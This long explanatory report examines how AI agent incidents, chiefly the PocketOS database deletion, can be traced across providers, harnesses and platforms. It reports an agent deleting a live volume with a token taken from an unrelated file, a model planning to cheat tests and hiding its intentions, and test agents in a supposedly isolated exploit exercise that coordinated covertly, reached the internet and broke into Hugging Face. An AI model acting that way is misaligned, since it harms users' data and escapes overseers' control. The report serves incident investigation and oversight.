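The two main model providers have since reached similar compromises. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across requests while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a problem unless the customer chooses to share more. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can store the monitored traffic in the customer's cloud account and send warnings directly to the customer. Anthropic said eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready.

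Willing's headline overstates the change, because 30-day retention is still required by default. In early December 2026, customers still had to turn on retention for covered models unless Anthropic had authorised an exception, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS offers eligible customers zero data retention for Fable 5 and 5.1, but only for internal use and until 31 December. For other Bedrock customers, AWS keeps Fable 5.1's prompts and outputs inside its own systems and need not share them with Anthropic.

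A rule designed to catch attackers could also preserve the record of an accident, but it doesn't cover every case. The PocketOS agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which is not a covered model, so the rule would not have applied to that run even if it had existed in April. Turning on retention affects only later requests, so a customer can't use it after a disaster to recover the model's earlier input. An honest user's mistake may never trigger the systems that look for misuse, although Anthropic includes destructive behaviour by agents among the dangers it wants to detect.

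The newer compromises are better for investigators than plain zero data retention because the deployer keeps some of the model's traffic. But the company that could retrain the model may receive a warning about a failure without the text that would explain it, unless the deployer chooses to share it.

### Reasoning that the harness cannot read

The model's reasoning is the hardest part of the record to obtain. In Bolin's account of Codex, OpenAI's server returns a piece of reasoning as a short readable summary and a block of encrypted text. Codex sends the encrypted block back with the next request so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning, but only OpenAI can decrypt it. Under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data, so an investigator would need the encrypted block from the customer, if the customer still has it, and OpenAI's help to decrypt it.

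Since the Claude 4 generation of 2025, Anthropic's models have generally returned summaries of their reasoning instead of the full reasoning. Claude Code's exported logs can contain even less. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, the event that records the model's response includes only its ordinary text and omits the reasoning and tool calls.

Full access would help, within limits. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that planned in its written reasoning to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests. That reasoning is direct evidence of how the failure arose, which the final output might not have provided. They also cite research in which models did not always state the real basis for their answers, and research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating taught it to hide its intentions. Still, reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than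 an explanation it writes afterwards, such as the PocketOS agent's confession.

### How OpenTelemetry records a run

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is a span, a timed record of one operation with a list of labelled facts called attributes. Each span has its own identifier, a trace identifier shared by all the spans in the same trace, and usually the identifier of the span that started it, so software can arrange the spans into a tree.

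OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to the operations and attributes of an AI agent. If Cursor had followed them, the PocketOS run could have started with an `invoke_agent` span, with a `chat` span below it for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each command. An investigator could have seen how many model calls came before the deletion, how long each took and which model was used.

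A trace can follow OpenTelemetry's conventions and still contain no record of the task the agent was given. The conventions assign each attribute a requirement level. The operation type and provider name are "Required". The agent and conversation identifiers are "Conditionally Required", which means that software should supply them when it has them. The response identifier and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, are "Recommended". The system instructions and the messages sent to the model, which would show the task, are only "Opt-In".

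Leaving out the text is sensible for everyday debugging, since prompts often contain customer data, but much less helpful after an accident. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* describes a compromise in which the software stores the text elsewhere, where the company can apply stricter access rules, and puts only a link in the trace. TinyFish also points out that the conventions have no attribute for a human approval and no way to tie an approval to the action it authorised. For PocketOS, a trace that followed the conventions would therefore not show whether somebody had approved the action.

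The conventions were still in "Development" in April 2026, as were those for individual model calls in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. Names can change between versions, so two companies that both use OpenTelemetry may have trouble combining their records.

Claude Code goes beyond the conventions in some ways, but the deployer has to switch on most of its recording. Tracing is off by default. Once it is on, Claude Code still hides prompts, tool input details and tool output until the deployer changes three more settings. Even then, it shortens long values. It also cuts each tool argument at 512 characters in the log of tool results, so a long script that an agent wrote and ran may appear there only in part. Settings in the project an agent is working on can also switch off log export, unless an administrator has locked them.

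When a user refuses a command, Claude Code records the decision but writes no tool result, because nothing ran. A company that collects only tool results would therefore be unable to count near misses, in which an agent proposes something seriously harmful and someone stops it.

Other harnesses work similarly. Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing* describes an agent that follows the conventions and connects the model calls, tool calls and sub-agents of a run in a single trace. Docker also leaves tracing off until the user turns it on.

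### Requests without a shared identifier

Even if every company kept all its records, an investigator would still have to work out which ones belong to the same run. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic reported that it had "no reliable way" to link separate requests to its API into sessions. It could follow entire sessions only in Claude Code, where it builds both the harness and the model. For other developers' agents, it had to study tool calls one at a time.

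Harnesses often resend the whole conversation with each request, so two requests that begin with the same long text probably belong together. But the texts no longer match if a harness summarises a long conversation to save space or gives part of the work to a second agent with a fresh context. Under zero data retention, there is soon no text to compare. Anthropic's difficulty in linking requests also matters beyond research, because a destructive run may look harmless when each request is viewed separately. For example, searching unrelated files for a token and deleting a volume are both common debugging steps.

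Claude Code shows that linking the records of two layers is technically simple when one company owns both. Every session, user prompt, model request and tool use has an identifier. When tracing is on and Claude Code is connected directly to Anthropic's API, it adds a `traceparent` header to each model request. The header contains the identifiers of the trace and the current span, so the server can attach its own records to the same trace. Claude Code sends the same header to some outside tools.

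Logs are harder to connect once a request leaves the company. By default, Claude Code does not send the header to third-party model providers. When it runs a shell command, it passes on the trace identifier in a variable that the command can read, but an ordinary command-line request to a cloud platform usually would not include it. A platform in Railway's position would receive the token and the instruction, with nothing to connect them to a particular agent run. Anthropic also warns that the format of Claude Code's local transcripts can change with any release, so software that matches them to other logs may stop working.

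OpenAI has a more limited version for ordinary support requests. Ezell and colleagues note that users who report a problem can include a conversation identifier, which OpenAI uses to find the logs. This works only if someone copies the identifier before it is lost and the logs exist when OpenAI looks for them.

### A minimum record for one run

Together, Ezell and colleagues' list and the identifiers Claude Code already uses form a practical minimum. Companies would not have to reveal their models' weights or entire codebases, and most of the content can stay where it is until an investigator has a reason to ask for it.

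| What to keep | Who supplies it | What joins it to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model and harness, runtime settings and permission settings | Model provider, harness and deployer | Run identifier |
| The context and response for each model call, with any reasoning available | Harness; model provider for what the harness can't read | Model request identifier |
| Each proposed action and who or what allowed or refused it | Harness | Tool-call identifier |
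| The command that ran and its result, including errors | Harness | Tool-call identifier |
| The request that arrived, and the state of the data before and after | Hosting platform | Platform request identifier and run identifier |
| The credential's purpose, permissions and location | Deployer and hosting platform | Credential identifier, never the secret itself |
| The harm and when someone noticed it | Deployer and affected parties | Identifier of the damaged resource, and the time |

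With such a record, an investigator could work backwards from the damage. The missing bookings lead to a volume, and Railway's log for that volume contains the deletion request. The run identifier in the request leads to the harness's records. There, the tool-call identifier links the command to the permission decision and the model's proposal, and the model request identifier lets the provider find the context that produced the proposal. The credential identifier leads separately to the person who created the token and the file where the agent found it.

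At present, the trail is most likely to break between the platform and the harness. If the request has no run identifier, an investigator has to match the two sets of records by time and token. That would probably have been enough for PocketOS, where one conspicuous deletion happened at a known time. It would be much harder at a company where fifty agents share one token. Sharing tokens is common enough that this problem alone would justify giving each agent its own credentials.

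A run identifier can be a random number, so sending it to the hosting platform reveals nothing about the task. The platform still has to store the identifier, and can't treat it as proof of who sent the request, because any program can omit or invent one. The platform therefore still relies on the token as evidence of authority.

The deployer should also copy the harness's part of the record to storage that the agent's credentials can't change. Otherwise, an agent that wipes a machine could erase the transcript, and a transcript that survives may expire before anyone asks for it.

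## Finding which layer caused the failure

An investigator with the full PocketOS trace would see a credential mismatch, a search through unrelated files, a token and a deletion, and could reasonably blame any one of them. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a long review of how coding agents fail and recover, Jarmak (2026) warns against blaming the last visible error, because that is often only where somebody detected the problem.

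A sound investigation has four stages. The investigator first confirms that the agent failed, rather than the environment or the test, and then looks for the step where the run went wrong. The third stage is to write down rival explanations for that step, and the fourth is to rerun the agent with one component changed to see which explanation fits the result. Most research so far concerns the second stage, but finding the step doesn't establish which company's layer caused the failure.

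### Ruling out the environment and the test

Tests are faulty often enough that it makes sense to check them first. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of coding tasks, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An agent can write good code for a broken task and still fail.

The machine an agent runs on can also cause a failure. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares scores on one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, under six allocations of computing resources. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the largest and smallest allocations. Extra capacity up to about three times the benchmark's specification mainly prevented spurious crashes. Beyond that, it helped agents solve tasks they would otherwise have failed.

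An environment can also inflate an agent's score. Cursor found that in 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 Max solved, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the code's version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Someone who didn't know the environment had changed would have concluded from those scores that the model had got worse.

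The same checks apply after a real incident, although there is no benchmark to audit. Anthropic distinguishes an agent's transcript from the outcome. For example, a booking agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the PocketOS case, the transcript made the data loss look worse than it was, because Railway still had a copy.

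The investigator should also check whether the agent's environment was faulty. Jarmak lists broken dependencies, outdated test data and permission mismatches among the faults that can make a correct action look defective. The PocketOS run began with a credential mismatch, which may have been an ordinary mistake in the staging setup. The mismatch was at most a contributing cause. Correcting it would have kept the agent from looking for a token in this run, but a different obstacle could have led it to look for one in another.

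### The decisive step

Failure attribution means identifying the component and the step at which a failed run went wrong. Researchers call that step the decisive step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a common definition, under which a step is a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. When several steps qualify, the earliest one counts:

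$$i^* = \min\{\, i : \text{correcting step } i \text{ would make the run succeed} \,\}.$$

Taking the earliest step guards against blaming a later one, a mistake that people and models both make. Once an agent has gone wrong, its later steps start from a bad position and often look worse than the original error. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. In their example, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. Its failed attempts to recover are much more conspicuous than the one plausible click.

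The earliest suspicious step isn't always the cause of the failure. *DeFA* (2026) describes a run in which one agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent compares two of the films' rankings at step 16, and a wrong count appears at step 19. The count depends on both earlier steps, but the method traces the failure to the comparison, as the human labellers had.

The decisive step is harder to identify when one agent checks another's work. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define it as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 5, and a second agent, assigned to catch invented facts, misses it at step 7. The run could still have recovered at step 6, so Chen and colleagues blame the checker at step 7. Jarmak accepts the rule but applies it only to assigned checks, so a checker that wasn't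 assigned to look for invented facts isn't responsible for missing one, even if it could have spotted it.

When a system samples its actions at random, almost any run could recover with enough luck, so literal inevitability is too strict a test. In practice, a labeller has to judge when recovery became very unlikely.

For PocketOS, the decisive step depends on whether Cursor's promised guardrails were on, which neither Crane nor Cursor has made clear. If they were on and should have covered this command, the run was still recoverable when the model proposed the deletion, so the decisive step was the harness's failure to stop it. If PocketOS had turned them off, the decisive step was something the model did. Railway is not at fault under this rule, because its API had no assigned duty to question a valid request.

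Yet Railway is the company that removed a cause. A decisive step differs from a root cause. A token that can delete anything and a platform without an undo are conditions that exist before the run starts, not steps in it, so a method that must choose one step from a trace can't choose either, however accurate it becomes.

### How well models find the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, which uses labelled logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Jarmak reports that the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases, but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

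The cause of a failure was hard to find partly because the logs recorded what each agent had written but not what it had read. Chen and colleagues examined the benchmark's 184 failures and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from such a log.

A second benchmark, TraceElephant, is built from 220 failed runs of three systems. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task, Magentic-One has a fixed team under an orchestrator, and SWE-Agent is a single coding agent. A relay between each system and its model copied every request and response. The traces also include metadata such as the agents' configuration and the system's design. Three experienced developers labelled the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step.

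Chen and colleagues' main automated investigator, an agent running on GPT-4o, had a component accuracy of 0.66 and a step accuracy of 0.30 when given full traces. Without the inputs and metadata, these fell to 0.54 and 0.17. Removing only the inputs lowered step accuracy to 0.19. That drop makes sense because an agent that reasoned badly can write the same thing as one that never received the relevant fact.

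Early errors were especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, the investigator located 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. People also found the task hard. Before discussing their answers, the three developers scored 0.72 for agreement on components and 0.64 for agreement on steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

Models newer than GPT-4o haven't solved the problem either. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) gave 218 of the same failures to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models found between 9.6% and 24.3% of the decisive steps. Zhu and Pu shortened each recorded request to 3,000 characters, so these scores can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's. Specialised methods do somewhat better. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use the internal activity of a small open model to trace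 how later steps depend on earlier ones. Their method found 47.6% of the decisive steps in one part of Who&When and 35.7% in the Captain-Agent part of TraceElephant.

These scores are high enough to help an engineer choose where to start reading, but too low to settle which company should pay for a repair. Jarmak makes a similar distinction. Software can rank the possible causes, but a named person should sign any attribution that changes a repair or assigns responsibility. If the evidence fits several causes, the verdict should be "unresolved", with a note of the missing observation that would have decided between them.

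The benchmarks also all divide agent systems into components, such as a planner, a web-browsing agent or a checker, rather than into layers. Better models won't remove this limitation, because one foundation model may be behind all of the components. If the planner failed at step 4, the model may have planned badly, or the harness may have given it a bad prompt.

### Traces that reveal a failure but hide its origin

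Zhu and Pu's main experiment measures how much a trace must contain for anyone to find the origin of a failure. They generated 312 synthetic traces in which an agent has to update one record, such as a support ticket. In 216 of them, their software planted a fault in which one component, early in the run, picks a valid reference to the wrong record. Nothing looks wrong until a later component follows the reference, the update to the wrong record succeeds, and a final check fails.

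Five models then read the same runs at different levels of detail. With full traces, they detected the failures almost perfectly. Their success at finding the step where the fault began ranged from 33.8% of cases for Qwen 3.7 Max to 97.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

Zhu and Pu next cut the traces down to fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry or OpenInference, a related standard for AI applications. Detection scores stayed at 99.5% or higher, but accuracy in identifying the origin step never exceeded 0.5%. About 99% of the answers named the update to the wrong record, which was the symptom. An investigator with a trace like that from PocketOS could be certain that the volume was gone and still blame the deletion request instead of an earlier step.

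The result is striking, but real faults are messier than planted ones, and nearly all of these faults work in the same way. The standard views are also conservative, because Zhu and Pu kept only a small set of generic fields, while OpenTelemetry lets companies opt in to recording full messages. Their result applies more to an agent whose owner has left the optional text switched off than to one that records everything the standard allows.

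When Zhu and Pu removed the decision content (which reference a component had chosen), every model's accuracy on the origin step fell to zero. A third limit is that no investigator could have averaged better than 50% on this test. Zhu and Pu had built the faulty traces in pairs that differ only in where the fault begins, so removing the decision makes the two traces in a pair identical. The models scored below 50% because 98.1% of their answers named the later step at which the bad reference took effect.

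Such pairs are also a good test of honesty, since the only correct answer is that the evidence doesn't identify one origin. Zhu and Pu told the models they could give that answer. On the more detailed of the ambiguous traces, Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin 12.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 87.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max every time. Telling the models to rule out the alternatives before answering helped the GPT and Claude models but made no difference to the other two. A company that asks a model to explain an incident from a thin trace may therefore get a confident answer that the trace can't support.

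### Testing a rival explanation by replay

After finding a candidate step, an investigator lists what could have produced it. Jarmak's list of the places where a fault can begin helps with this. The model may have reasoned badly from adequate evidence, or the evidence may have been out of date. A safety check may have crashed, or it may have run correctly but been unable to detect this kind of fault.

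At least three explanations for the PocketOS deletion are worth testing. The model may tend to use any credential it finds. The harness may have left out the fact that the volume held live data, or buried it under other text. Or the written rules may have been too narrow, since the one the agent quoted mentions only git commands.

Each explanation predicts a different result if the investigator changes the text the model reads. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a way to test this without repeating the whole task. The investigator goes back to one decision, edits the context $c_t$ that the harness built, and has the model decide again. A full rerun takes more compute and is harder to interpret, because later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit.

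An investigator could add one line to the PocketOS trace saying that the volume held the live database. If the model then stopped proposing the deletion, the missing fact would be a likely cause, and whoever controls the context could supply it. If the model still proposed it, more information would be unlikely to help. The investigator would also need a control, such as an irrelevant line of the same length. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) mentions a related control, comparing each changed action with a placebo run that repeats the original action.

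*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) gives the general formula. If $\tau$ is the original run, $U$ measures how well a run turned out and $e_i$ is one event in it, the effect of the event is

$$\Delta U(e_i) = U(\tau) - U(\tau[e_i \rightarrow \varnothing]),$$

where the second term is the result of removing or neutralising the event and running the agent again from there. A negative number means that the event did harm. One rerun isn't enough, because the model might have chosen differently anyway. The tool in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore resamples a step and measures how the whole distribution of outcomes shifts. So far, the evidence that it works comes from synthetic cases with known causes.

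Replay has added only a little accuracy on TraceElephant. Chen and colleagues had their investigator propose up to three suspected steps, altered the input at each one, and watched the next three steps. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more of the 220 failures, and component accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. Their replays never ran a task to the end, so a more thorough version might do better.

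A replay can also differ from the original run in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, then restored each one. The restored states matched the saved ones exactly, but the restored run diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The runs diverged because the snapshots left out the position of the random-number generator. Comparing restored copies would not have revealed the problem, because they all behaved the same way. Once the snapshots included the generator's position, all 24 restored runs matched the live ones.

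That experiment used no language model, and the final results were the same in every case, so nobody knows how much such differences would change an attribution. An investigator should still replay the run unedited before changing anything and measure how often it matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that exact replay may be impossible for models that a provider hosts. In that case, the investigator can run the original and changed versions many times and compare their failure rates.

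### Changing the model or the harness

Editing the context can show that a missing fact mattered. The investigator has to swap whole components to find out whether another model would have succeeded without the fact, or whether another harness would have supplied it.

Suppose someone rebuilt the PocketOS situation with a fake Railway API and a powerful token in an unrelated file, then ran Claude Opus 4.6 and a second model, each in Cursor and in a second harness. If Opus deleted the volume in both harnesses and the other model never did, the model would be the most likely cause. If both models deleted it only in Cursor, the most likely cause would be the harness. If all four pairings deleted it about equally often, changing the model or the harness would achieve little, and the token and the API would deserve more attention.

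The largest experiment of this kind is the October 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues. They crossed four harnesses with four models on six sets of tasks and added two systems in which a model ran only in its developer's harness, for a total of 111 settings and 52,168 runs. On a set of 45 code repairs, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat MiniMax M3 36.1% to 30.6% in Codex CLI, but MiniMax M3 won 62.8% to 32.2% in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Testing the two models in only one of these harnesses would therefore have given the wrong ranking for the other.

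They also separated two kinds of failure that a single score combines. A run can stop abnormally or produce output the test can't mark, or it can finish cleanly without solving the task. On a set of long, multi-day tasks, Kimi K2.7 finished 100% of its runs cleanly in Codex CLI but scored only 12.0 out of 100. In OpenCode, it finished 88% cleanly and scored 70.4. A monitor that counted only crashes would have wrongly ranked the Codex CLI pairing higher.

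The Kimi case also shows why plausible causes need to be tested. Zhang and colleagues searched the logs for gaps where the model said it would act and then didn't. They found these gaps in 40.5% of runs in Pi, another harness with a very low score, and in none of the runs in OpenCode. But within Pi and Codex CLI, runs with a gap scored less than 1.3 points below runs without one, so the gaps can't account for most of the difference in scores.

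*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) compared a minimal harness with the more elaborate OpenCode, using ten Qwen and DeepSeek models and three kinds of software task. On code repair, OpenCode's lead over the minimal harness shrank from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. The pattern reversed for writing a whole program from scratch, where only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. So whether the harness limits an agent's performance depends on both the model and the task.

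Hu and colleagues then added parts to the minimal harness one at a time. Dedicated tools for reading and editing files raised the program-writing score by 4.57 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.54 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Context compression, which shortens the history to save space, lowered the scores by 4.86 and 3.85 points, respectively. Hu and colleagues suggest that compression removed requirements that the model still needed. In a trace that records only outputs, this would look like a memory failure in the model, although the harness had deleted the text.

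The parts also affect one another. With all of them switched on, the scores rose by 7.37 and 6.21 points, less than the sum of the gains from the two most helpful parts.

Small gaps in such studies may be noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a coding benchmark and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Scores varied even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. OpenCode's 2.67-point lead could therefore be partly chance. Hu and colleagues measured that lead on SWE-Bench Pro, which has many broken tasks, though both harnesses faced the same ones.

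### The interaction residual

When a failure rate depends on the combination of model and harness, asking which one is to blame has no clean answer. Zhang and colleagues measure this with an interaction residual. Let $v_{m,h}$ be the rate for model $m$ in harness $h$, and let a dot stand for an average over that position. The residual is

$$\Delta_{m,h} = v_{m,h} - v_{m,\cdot} - v_{\cdot,h} + v_{\cdot,\cdot}.$$

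The residual is the difference between how a pairing of model and harness performs and how it would perform if each made a fixed contribution. Zhang and colleagues apply the formula to the share of runs that finish cleanly, so a positive residual is good in their study. The formula works equally well with failure rates, but a positive residual is then bad.

Here is an invented example, with the share of runs in which an agent deletes something it shouldn't.

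| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Model B | 3% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Average | 6.5% | 2% | 4.25% |

Model A's average failure rate is 6%, harness X's is 6.5%, and the overall average is 4.25%. If the effects of the model and harness simply added up, model A in harness X would fail in 6 + 6.5 − 4.25 = 8.25% of runs. It actually fails in 10%, and the residual of 1.75 points comes from the combination of the two.

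Model A's provider could point out that its model fails only 2% of the time in harness Y, and the maker of harness X could reply that model B fails only 3% of the time in its harness. Both statements would be true, but neither explains why model A fails 10% of the time in harness X. Perhaps harness X describes a tool in a way that only model A misreads. The maker of harness X could then fix the problem by rewriting the description, or model A's provider could fix it by training the model to read the description correctly.

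The residual is smaller than the pairing's full effect. Moving from harness Y to harness X raises model A's failure rate by eight points and model B's by one, a difference of seven. The formula spreads those seven points evenly over the four pairings, so each residual is either plus or minus 1.75. Model B in harness Y has the same residual as model A in harness X, plus 1.75, even though it fails in only 2% of runs, so an investigator should look at the residuals and the original rates together.

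Measuring a residual also takes many runs. With 100 runs of each pairing in this example, the standard error is about one point, so a true residual of 1.75 would be hard to distinguish from zero. With 400 runs of each, the standard error falls to about half a point.

Real residuals can be much larger. Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI finished cleanly 17.6 points less often than expected on the code repairs, and 14.4 points more often than expected on a set of long planning tasks. The average residual over all six sets of tasks was only 0.1, which would have hidden both differences. A model and a harness could have a good general compatibility score but do badly at the task that led to an incident. Neither study measured destructive actions, so it is unknown how large the residuals are for accidents like PocketOS's.

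### Which company could run each test

Each test needs a different kind of access, and the companies don't all have it.

| Test | What it requires | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Check the outcome and the environment | The real state of the data, and the service's logs | Hosting platform and deployer |
| Repeat one decision with an edited context | The original context and the same model version | Model provider, harness maker or deployer, if it has the text |
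| Put another model in the same harness | A harness that accepts other models, and a copy of the environment | Harness maker; deployer, if the product offers a choice |
| Put the same model in another harness | Access to the model and a second harness | Model provider, deployer or outside researcher |
| Change one part of the harness | The harness's code | Harness maker; anyone, if the code is open |
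| Change the model's training | The weights and the training process | Model provider; others, if the weights are open |
| Change a permission or a platform rule | A test account, or control of the service | Deployer for permissions; hosting platform for its own rules |

The harness maker is in the best position to tell whether the model or the harness caused a failure, because it can change its own code and, in a product like Cursor, run several companies' models. In its experiment with the sealed version history, Cursor ran a controlled test on another company's model without that company's help. But this advantage depends on business relationships. If OpenAI stops supplying its models to Grok Build, Cursor's successor, the maker of Grok Build will have fewer models to compare.

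A model provider can run its model in several harnesses and compare unreleased versions. But it may not have the instructions, tools and files that a customer's harness combined. For example, a reconstruction of the PocketOS failure would not reproduce it without the unrelated file containing the token.

Hosting platforms have the simplest tests because their part of the system needs no model, but those tests can't show why an agent tried to delete something.

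Deployers can run some tests themselves. PocketOS could give an agent a fake token and an empty volume, choose a different model from the menu, and count the deletions. It could also repeat the test with a token that has fewer permissions, without anyone else's cooperation. But a deployer usually can't tell whether a surprising result came from the model's training or from a prompt that the harness doesn't display.

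Outside researchers have published the broadest comparisons, but mostly for models whose weights anyone can download. Hu and colleagues chose such models so that others could reproduce their work. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in only one harness, Codex CLI, so they couldn't calculate a residual for it. The PocketOS deletion involved a Claude model, but neither study included one in its main comparison.

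The companies' incentives differ too. A harness maker has reason to publish a test in which another model behaves better in its harness, and a model provider has reason to publish one in which its model behaves better in another harness. In the invented example, each company could publish one accurate row or column of the table and leave out the cell that explains the accident. An investigator would need all four rates, from runs of the same task in the same environment.

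## Failures in companies that held the whole record

Failures can be slow to understand even when one company holds nearly all of the record, rather than four companies each holding part of it. Anthropic and OpenAI have each had failures in which the company trained the model, ran most of the software around it and stored the logs. Most of those failures lasted for weeks or months before anyone at the company understood them.

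A stored log is useful only if someone has permission to open it, a reason to do so, and enough context to recognise a failure. That person also has to reach somebody who can stop the failure.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three bugs in the systems that serve its models. The first began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to land there again, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

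Updates in late August introduced the other two bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other could make a server drop the token, a word or part of a word, that the model was most likely to produce next. Anthropic had seen tokens disappear in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August its engineers believed they had fixed the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault.

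All three faults were in the model provider's layer, but none was in the model's weights. The context $c_t$ and the weights could stay the same, but the machinery that draws the proposal $y_t$ was faulty, so retraining the model would not have fixed it. A deployer who swapped Claude for another model in the same harness would have correctly traced the faults to the provider, but would have wrongly concluded that the model caused them.

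Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. It rolled back the change behind the stray characters on 2 September and deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after that error began. The early complaints had looked like the usual variation in user feedback. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy controls also limited when engineers could read the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs, especially conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

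Anthropic doesn't estimate how much delay the privacy controls caused. They were probably not the main obstacle. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but nobody connected the two at first. Connecting them required only dated lists of complaints and changes, with no private text in either.

Customers learned the scale of the problem later still. On 9 September, Willison (2025) quoted a notice in which Anthropic said the problem had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was accurate for most of the month but not for the worst hour. On 12 September, Anthropic announced on the incident's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. It added a link to the full postmortem on 17 September.

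Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on the systems customers use. It added a test for unexpected characters before each release. It also promised tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Six months later, users complained about Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions, some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's replies, and a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirms that the problem was real and attributes it to three changes.

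| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to stop long pauses | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Cleared old reasoning from idle sessions, but by mistake kept clearing it on every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Added strict word limits to the system prompt | 16 April to 20 April | One evaluation fell by 3% |

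This time the harness was at fault. Developers who used the same models through Anthropic's API were unaffected, and Willison (2026) concluded that the models were not to blame. The corrections did belong in the harness, but the causes also involved the model and the API. Anthropic wrote the word limits because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was wordier than the one before. It traced the forgetting bug to the point where Claude Code's context management, the API and the model's extended reasoning meet.

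Anthropic began investigating in early March, when the first complaints again looked like normal variation. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Two unrelated experiments hid the forgetting bug from Anthropic's staff in most sessions, even when they tested the public version. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and confirming its cause took more than a week.

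The word limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found their effect only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. It had lacked this controlled comparison, which an outside investigator would also want to run, and more logs would not have helped much.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review. Opus 4.7 found the forgetting bug when it also had the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. Anthropic is now adding that context to its code reviews. It also promised to test every change to the system prompt on each model, introduce risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the same version as the public. It said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible.

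### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off and the agents supposedly isolated from the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

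OpenAI trained both models, ran the agents and hosted the test environment. Its records contained warnings two months before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents had done | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for one another on an improvised message board inside an internal service | OpenAI's report mentions no one noticing that day |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
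| 27 June | Probed the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
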